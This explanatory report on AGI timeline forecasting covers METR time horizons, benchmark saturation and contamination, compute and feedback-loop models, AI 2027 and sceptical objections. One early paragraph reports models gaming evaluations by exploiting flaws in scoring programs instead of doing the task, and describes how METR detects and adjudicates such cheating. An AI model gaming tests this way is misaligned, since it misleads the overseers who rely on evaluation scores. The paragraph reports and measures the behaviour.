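METR's suite has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those when it released the suite. A model that passes nearly every task has too few failures to estimate precisely the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is why the top of Claude Opus 4.6's confidence interval is 12 times the bottom. Since May 2026, METR's tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

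Cheating also makes horizons hard to measure, because models sometimes get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR uses software to search for such attempts, has people check the suspicious ones, and then decides how to score them. In June 2026 it reported that the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on that decision. Counting cheating attempts as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at the 89-day rate. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

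Human working time may also be a poor measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, October 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and there is no similar flat range among longer tasks. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of the flat range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it, so part of the growth since 2023 required relatively little improvement in capability.

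Some critics object that a 50% success rate is too low a standard. METR answers that the required success rate hardly affects the trend, since Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days at 80% success and 207 at 50%. A higher required success rate does delay the forecast date, because 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The difference is far larger at 99%. The model in the earlier example has a two-hour horizon at 50% success, and the formula gives it a 99% horizon of about 35 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

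Other critics think the standard is too strict for AI, because people fail long tasks too. In Kwa and colleagues' two suites of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares how fast success falls with task length for models and for people. If the two curves fall at nearly the same rate, the task length at which people overtake the model can be absurdly long, like the 444 billion minutes (more than 800,000 years) in the title. That number is useless as a forecast, but it shows how much a horizon depends on the standard of comparison.

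The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They come with clear instructions, and a program can check the answers. METR raised this in its first announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where it wrote that it is unclear how longer horizons translate into real-world impact. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved about as fast on them as on the tidier ones. METR later found that performance also drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of using an automatic score.

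*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (November 2026), compares these horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Projections from benchmark scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

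Much of that gap could come from whose completion times are used. Experts working on their own projects are far faster than METR's contractors, and if they are 10 to 18 times faster, only a factor of two to four remains. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of requests fail because the instructions are unclear or a tool crashes, a model needs 94% success on the rest to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.86, these failures alone make its 80% horizon five times shorter. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for such failures, so they should not explain much of the gap for that figure.

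A constant gap would only delay the dates. More importantly, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the slower growth continues, the extrapolations above are wrong about the rate as well as the starting point.

METR has responded by changing its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a new round of results. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on coverage in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where success requires judgement. When METR asked models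 to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR has also defended its choice of an exponential curve, which fits the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date). METR has seen no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped curve would require, but the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so a good fit to past data can't rule out a later slowdown. Another forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget.

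### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single set of tasks can give a distorted picture, so the research group Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation resembles METR's:

score on a benchmark = σ(slope × (model's ability − benchmark's difficulty))

Epoch AI chooses the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. This lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. If models A and B both took one test, and B and C both took another, B's results link A to C. For this index, Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the AI scores alone, whereas time horizons need human working times to set the scale.

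GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. That is about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the rate was about 16 points a year. The index therefore shows that growth sped up once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since.

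Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would be three doublings, or one every four months, in line with the AI Security Institute's estimate. But the rule comes from models that METR has tested, so the agreement is little evidence about longer tasks. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which METR's 228-task suite could not confirm.

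Lewis (2026) raises a deeper problem with measuring the speed of progress, arguing in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether a rise from 126 to 131 on a capability index is the same improvement as a rise from 162 to 167. So "90% faster" describes growth in the index and may not describe growth in AI ability.

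The same doubt applies to the latest claim of acceleration. On 5 November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the estimate on Anthropic's index as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive.

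### How quickly benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was saturated after 14 months.

FrontierMath Tier 4 had 50 problems at its launch in July 2025, and the best model solved two or three of them, about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected set of 43, after finding errors that affected 42% of the problems across all tiers of FrontierMath. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A model twice as capable as GPT-6 Astra could raise that score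 by at most 2.4 percentage points. The score was nearly as uninformative at the start, when a model could improve a great deal and still solve almost none of the problems.

Contamination can also spoil a benchmark. If the problems or their solutions are in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public software projects, and found that leading models had seen some of them in training. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI examined also had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the share across the whole benchmark is probably lower. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, which makes the trend hard to interpret. Kwa and colleagues had used this benchmark to check their results,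 and it gave a doubling time of only about 70 days.

Sarma and colleagues recommend hidden test sets and benchmarks with new questions every month. These help with contamination, but the questions can still become too easy for the models. One research team measured how well models answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the team's median forecast was that time horizons on this test could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes, and the model is close to saturating the test.

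Longer tasks would let METR measure its trend further, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. Having three people each attempt 20 tasks of a month each would take about 10,000 hours, four times as much human work as went into the original study. Each attempt would also last a month, while AI time horizons may double in three or four months.

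## Modelling the causes of progress

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drove progress in the past will keep driving it at the same rate. Some forecasters instead model the causes: computing power, better training methods, and the people or AI systems that do the research. They can then ask what happens if money for chips runs short, or if AI takes over much of the research. But every cause needs its own estimate, and one bad estimate can move the predicted date of AGI by decades.

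### Biological Anchors

The best-known model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, which put the median date for AGI around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, describes the calculation and its main error.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, measured in FLOPs, or single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the strongest language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs. Nobody knew the figure for AGI, so Cotra made several guesses based on biology and gave each a weight. One guess was based on the computing power of a human brain, and another on the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution.

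She then projected how fast developers' effective compute would grow:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation. Suppose that in one year spending triples, a dollar buys 25% more computation, and algorithms become four times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold (3 × 1.25 × 4).

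The last step is to find the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement. If growth is steady,

years needed = log(gap) / log(yearly growth)

where the gap is the requirement divided by what developers have today. At 15-fold growth, a gap of 10,000 closes in 3.4 years and a gap of 10 billion in 8.5 years. The second gap is a million times larger but takes only two and a half times as long. The table adds two slower rates, the growth Cotra's inputs implied and the growth that took place.

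| Yearly growth in effective compute | Gap of 10,000 | Gap of 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (forecast) | 7.2 years | 18.0 years |
| 10.7-fold (actual) | 3.9 years | 9.7 years |
| 15-fold | 3.4 years | 8.5 years |

Cotra's forecast was wrong about the growth rate. In 2025 John Crox compared the forecast with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had predicted spending and the price of computation fairly well, and so had foreseen the huge growth in data centres. She left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Her largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve 1.3-fold a year but which improved about 3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference between the predicted growth of 3.6-fold a year and the actual 10.7-fold.

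Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She relied mostly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can't directly optimise the training of a system that nobody has built. Most of the error came from the evidence, though, since a 1.7-fold improvement is also far below a 3-fold one. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover, than on easy ones like matching AlexNet.

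The biological guesses mattered less than they seemed to, although critics at the time mostly attacked them. Astral Codex Ten notes that the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. Errors in the guesses have little effect because the formula assumes 10.7-fold annual growth, so a requirement that is ten times too high delays the predicted arrival of AGI by only one year.

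Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made the more useful criticism that Cotra had entered some of the most important inputs as single numbers instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. If physical compute grows 2.8-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency might improve anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, a 10-billion-fold gap could take from 11 to 18 years to close. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters' current medians.

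Cotra had moved her median forecast to 2040 by 2022. The case for a date near 2050 assumed that effective compute would grow slowly, but it grew much faster. Her method has held up better than that date, but it still relies on a guess about how much computation AGI requires, which nobody can check before AGI exists.

### Limits on the growth of compute

Physical compute contributes a factor of about 3.6 to the 10.7-fold yearly growth, and algorithms contribute a factor of about 3. Physical compute can't keep growing at this rate indefinitely. If a training run costs $1 billion and spending triples every year, a run would cost $1 trillion, close to 1% of world output, after a little over six years. Making runs longer would help only temporarily. If runs started at three months and doubled in length every year, they would take four years by the fourth doubling, and their methods would be out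 of date before they finished.

If physical compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year, a 10,000-fold gap would take 8.4 years to close instead of 3.9. It may take even longer, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that defined the automated coder, expects growth in training compute and in the research workforce to slow. It uses "takeoff" to mean the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). Because of the expected slowdown, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) moves the group's projected takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The group's best guess in February 2026 was that no developer had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released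 a year earlier. It was very unsure, because developers publish little about the size of their runs.

METR found no evidence at Anthropic of a major obstacle in computing power, data or algorithms over the next 12 months. But METR changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during its investigation and is not confident in this conclusion, as Infobae reports.

### The research feedback loop

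Better AI can help researchers make still better AI. Economists' models of research suggest a simple way to work out whether this loop speeds up or dies away. Let S be the level of AI software, so that doubling S means getting twice as much from the same chips. Let L be the amount of research labour. The proportional growth rate of S is then

growth rate = k × L^a × S^(−b)

The constant *k* sets the overall speed. The exponent *a* measures how much extra researchers help. If *a* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, while a lower value means they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how much harder new improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones.

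L depends on hiring while people do the research. If AI does all of it instead, doubling S lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L is proportional to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(a−b), and each doubling of S takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before.

A modest difference in b can determine whether progress accelerates or slows. With a = 1 and b = 0.8, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. With b = 1.2, each takes 1.15 times as long, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the research. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (a roughly thousandfold improvement) take 5.8 years in the first case and 20 years in the second.

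In the accelerating case, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years, which no real process can achieve. A physical limit, or a step that takes a fixed amount of time, must eventually stop the doublings from getting shorter. Training is one such step, since developers have to train a new model to benefit from most software improvements. When the AI Futures Project added training time to its own forecasting model in August 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely in the forecast.

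A shortage of compute for experiments can also break the loop. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as chips to run on. Suppose research effort depends on both labour and experimental compute C, and replace L^a in the formula with

(L^c × C^(1−c))^a

Here c is between 0 and 1 and measures how much labour matters compared with compute. If C stays fixed and a is 1, each doubling takes 2^(b−c) times as long as the last.

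| Weight on labour (c) | Doubling-time ratio if b = 0.8 | Doubling-time ratio if b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (labour only) | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 0.75 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.62 |

With b = 0.8, progress accelerates only if c is above 0.8. Giving experiments a quarter of the weight is enough to make progress slow down instead of accelerate. Buying more chips would help, but then the loop depends on factories and electricity as well as software. AI might also choose its experiments better and learn more from each one. Forecasters call this skill research taste, and much of their disagreement about takeoff is about how quickly AI will acquire it.

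Under the same formula, progress speeds up less than the work does. If c is 0.5 and AI doubles every researcher's output, progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.4 (2^0.5).

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of Cotra's model that included the possibility of AI improving itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Crox later put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. Correcting the growth rate moved the date 13 years earlier, three more than including self-improvement had.

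### AI 2027 and its critics

The loop became widely known through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of happening, were later. A forecaster can give 2027 a higher chance than any other single year and still think it will probably happen later.

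The scenario relied on a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI company's coding work far faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. One version extended METR's time horizons, starting from 15 minutes at 80% success with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland chose 10 years as the horizon a superhuman coder would need, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. The model then added time for the system to become cheap and shortened the wait to account for AI speeding up research in the meantime.

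Each forecaster gave about a 40% chance to ordinary exponential growth and a similar chance to faster growth, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Critics who worked through the code objected most strongly to the second curve. The time it needs for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes. The curve reaches an infinite time horizon on a fixed date, and the starting horizon and the target have little effect on the forecast. The table shows how long the model takes to reach three targets, before any adjustment for AI speeding up research.

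| Target horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| A trillion years of work | 53 | 238 months | 45 months |

With the accelerating curve, making the target trillions of times longer adds only about 16 months to the forecast. When one user of the model changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026. The forecast hardly responds to the ability of current models, so its date comes mostly from the assumed curve and very little from METR's measurements.

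The forecasters expected faster-than-exponential growth partly because METR's doubling time had recently shortened. They also thought that a person needs to learn less to go from one-month projects to two-month projects than to go from one-day projects to two-day ones. Critics replied that the recent speed-up could be a single jump to a faster but steady rate. They also doubted that each doubling in project length gets easier for AI, because the internet has far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones. Neither argument justifies exactly 10%, and the original model treated that number as certain, although it was one of the numbers that most affected the result.

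Lifland checked the critique for factual errors and accepted some of it. He withdrew one argument for the accelerating curve and added uncertainty about the 10% figure in a revised version, but still disagreed about method. He had also never fully trusted the model. Its median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own overall forecast was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. In 2026 he still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

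### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated.

The new model simulates the feedback loop directly. At each step, it combines human programmers and AI systems into total coding labour, then uses that total, experimental compute and research taste to calculate how quickly software improves. The improved software raises the labour available in the next step. Time horizons set the level of effective compute at which the automated coder arrives.

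People using the same model choose different inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, expected research taste to improve with a slope of 3.0, while Lifland chose 2.1. Changing only that number to 2.1 in Kokotajlo's version increases the time between automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years, according to the project.

In 2026, both men moved their dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo, and he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one.

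| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

In August the group stopped relying on time horizons alone. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. The group added a second method based on revenue and a third based on coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It prefers the third method.

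The simplest version of the uplift method has three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently made programmers twice as fast, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) = 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

That gives May 2028, counting from August 2026. The result depends heavily on how much AI helps today, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months, or May 2029.

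All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. This agreement is weaker support than three independent estimates would provide, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. Another member, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

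These forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. A pause, a new law or an agreement between developers would delay AGI, so the forecasts are not directly comparable with surveys of when people expect AGI to arrive.

### Grading AI 2027 against events

A detailed scenario can also be used to measure actual progress. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the numbers in AI 2027 with what had happened in 2025 and estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

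Individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in the runs of the group's original model where the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. It was growing only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had published alongside the scenario, but that curve contained an error.

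The overall percentage depends on how the results are averaged. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group preferred to average by category, which gives 58% to 66%. By August 2026 its estimate had risen to 70% to 90%, partly because it had dropped some old predictions and changed how it measured others. It calculated that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would produce an automated coder in mid-2027.

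The scenario also included predictions that don't fit on a scale. It correctly predicted that coding agents would be impressive but unreliable and expensive. In the scenario, the leading American developer was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was two months at most. The scenario also had the Chinese government combining the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group found no sign of that.

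### How strong the loop is today

The group abandoned its gradual revisions in November, after METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

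Lifland and colleagues started from METR's estimates that progress had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025 and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. They then used several methods to project this speed-up forward. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI leads gives late 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 gives a median of February 2027.

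But a speed-up of 1.7 was very unlikely under the model. Even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance of one that large by November. Anyone who trusted the model would need strong evidence to believe in such a speed-up, because raising a 4% chance to even odds takes evidence that is 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. The group took the result as a sign that the model was wrong, but could not establish which part had failed. Using the remaining runs to predict 2027 assumes that they are also right about the next year.

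METR thinks the overall speed-up could be as small as 1.3 or as large as 3. Applying the same 80% share gives an AI contribution of between 1.24 and 2.6. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026, a range that includes the lower figure. The evidence is therefore compatible with both the modest feedback that many researchers expected and the rapid feedback that Lifland and colleagues now forecast.

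Employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees answered with little thought and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. People can also misjudge their own gains. In a randomised trial of early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI.

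If the employees are right and experimental compute is the only obstacle, the weight on labour in the earlier formula must be about 0.21 for 12-fold labour to produce a 1.7-fold speed-up. With a weight that low, the loop would slow down unless Anthropic kept adding chips. If the employees are exaggerating and their true gain is threefold, the weight rises to about 0.48. Either value is too low for the loop to accelerate on software alone with b = 0.8, though better research taste could change that, and the formula simplifies a complicated company. A large productivity gain combined with a small speed-up is a reason to doubt a runaway loop, although either figure alone might seem to support one.

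METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Other possible causes include new ideas from people and, as Naam suspects, catching up with competitors. The slow recent growth he found in OpenAI's internal data is also hard to reconcile with a strong feedback loop across the industry.

The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. Looking only at Anthropic's released models, one can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its earlier pace. METR's higher estimate depends partly on newer models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had earlier given a speed-up of about 1.7 without those models.

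Anthropic makes a more cautious claim than some of its readers do. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. He defended removing much of the evidence from the public report, saying it could show competitors how to go faster. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

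The next year should help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic was mainly catching up, its pace should slow as it draws level with its competitors. If AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should stay high or keep rising, and other developers that use AI as heavily should show the same pattern.

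## The main objections to near-term dates

Four objections apply to near-term AGI dates however they were forecast. Some critics think current AI lacks an ability that AGI needs. Others doubt that AGI is a single event with a single date, expect its effects to come decades after the technology, or distrust the forecasters.

### Missing abilities

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a system that only predicts the next word can't reach human-level intelligence. Sarma and colleagues summarise his case as saying that language models lack sensory grounding, the capacity to plan, and a world model. A world model is an internal picture of how things behave that lets a person foresee the result of an action. For example, someone who sees a glass at the edge of a table knows that a nudge could knock it off, without having read about it. LeCun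 proposes a different design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which would learn abstract features of the world by observing it.

The best reply to LeCun turns his argument into a question that experiments can answer. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that a large enough neural network can in principle represent a world model, so LeCun must mean that models can't learn one from text. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments reduce to the same claim, that human-level language is computable but not learnable from a feasible amount of data. Developers also no longer train on text alone, so their models may not have the limits of models trained only on text.

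LeCun's own date is earlier than his reputation suggests. In October 2024 he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. That range overlaps with many near-term forecasts, and he disagrees with them mostly about the method.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts deep learning as a whole, and one of his main complaints is that it is unreliable. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. If it catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, that figure rises to 90%. METR's time horizons have grown about as fast at 80% success as at 50%, so models have become more reliable, but nobody has good measurements at 99%.

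Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel object that models don't learn from experience as well as people do. According to 80,000 Hours, Patel thinks models have become impressive as fast as optimists predicted but useful only as fast as pessimists predicted. A new employee learns from a few examples and keeps improving for months, while a model soon stops getting better at the job. Karpathy told Patel that AGI was about a decade away, citing this gap as one reason.

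Engineers can partly make up for a model's limited ability to learn on the job by letting it keep notes. A developer can also retrain one model and update every copy, whereas each employee has to learn separately. The strength of the objection depends mainly on how much of a job people can write down. A note can record that a client likes short reports, but it is harder to write down how to tell which of the client's complaints are serious. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the same job for six months without retraining it, then comparing its last month with its first.

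Skills also may not transfer between tasks. Developers hoped that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would make models better at messier work too. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 the models improved greatly at mathematics but still struggled to book a flight, and it attributes later progress on such tasks to training on them specifically. Reinforcement learning of this kind is also inefficient, because a model may generate hundreds of pages of reasoning and the only feedback is whether its answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that it might use computing power one-millionth as efficiently as pretraining.

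Sarma and colleagues also cite estimates that high-quality public text may run out between 2026 and 2032. They think the most informative evidence will come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. The case for a missing ability weakens if the resulting models handle unfamiliar problems well and strengthens if they improve only on tasks like those in their training.

### The intractability theorem

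*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a much stronger claim. It claims to prove that no machine-learning method, present or future, can produce human-like cognition from data in a feasible amount of time. If the proof holds, today's trends can't lead to AGI.

Their proof imagines an engineer who collects examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. The engineer must find a program A, below a fixed length, that behaves in a roughly human way. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of human-like ones in situation s. The program is good enough if

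Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length of a situation's description, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. This requirement is very weak. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better.

The other assumptions also make the engineer's task easier. The data contain no errors, any learning method is allowed, a suitable program certainly exists, and the engineer doesn't have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the problem is still intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a power of n. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Like most results of this kind, the theorem relies on a widely believed but unproven assumption about which problems computers can solve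 quickly.

The proof works by contradiction, using a problem that Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. In that problem, a computer receives examples with yes-or-no labels. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the computer must decide which is the case. Suppose the engineer had a fast learning method. The computer could run it several times on the labelled examples and test each resulting program on new ones. If the best program beat chance, a perfect one would exist. If it didn't, no perfect program would exist. The method would therefore solve Hirahara's intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

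Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. Hirahara's examples can come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, whereas human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on Hirahara's examples. The proof therefore shows only that every fast method fails on some distribution, which researchers already knew, and not that all fast methods fail on human behaviour.

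Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. The same proof would show that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, though neural networks do this successfully. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

Defenders of the theorem could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose output nobody can learn to predict, such as encryption. But people need pen and paper for long calculations, and a model given the written steps may learn them easily. Hiding the steps or a secret key would make the task impossible, but also irrelevant, since AGI doesn't have to guess the output of a secret code.

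Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that real engineers face worse conditions than their imaginary engineer, so the real problem must be at least as hard. That doesn't follow, because their version of the problem is easier in some ways but much harder in another, since it requires the method to work on every distribution.

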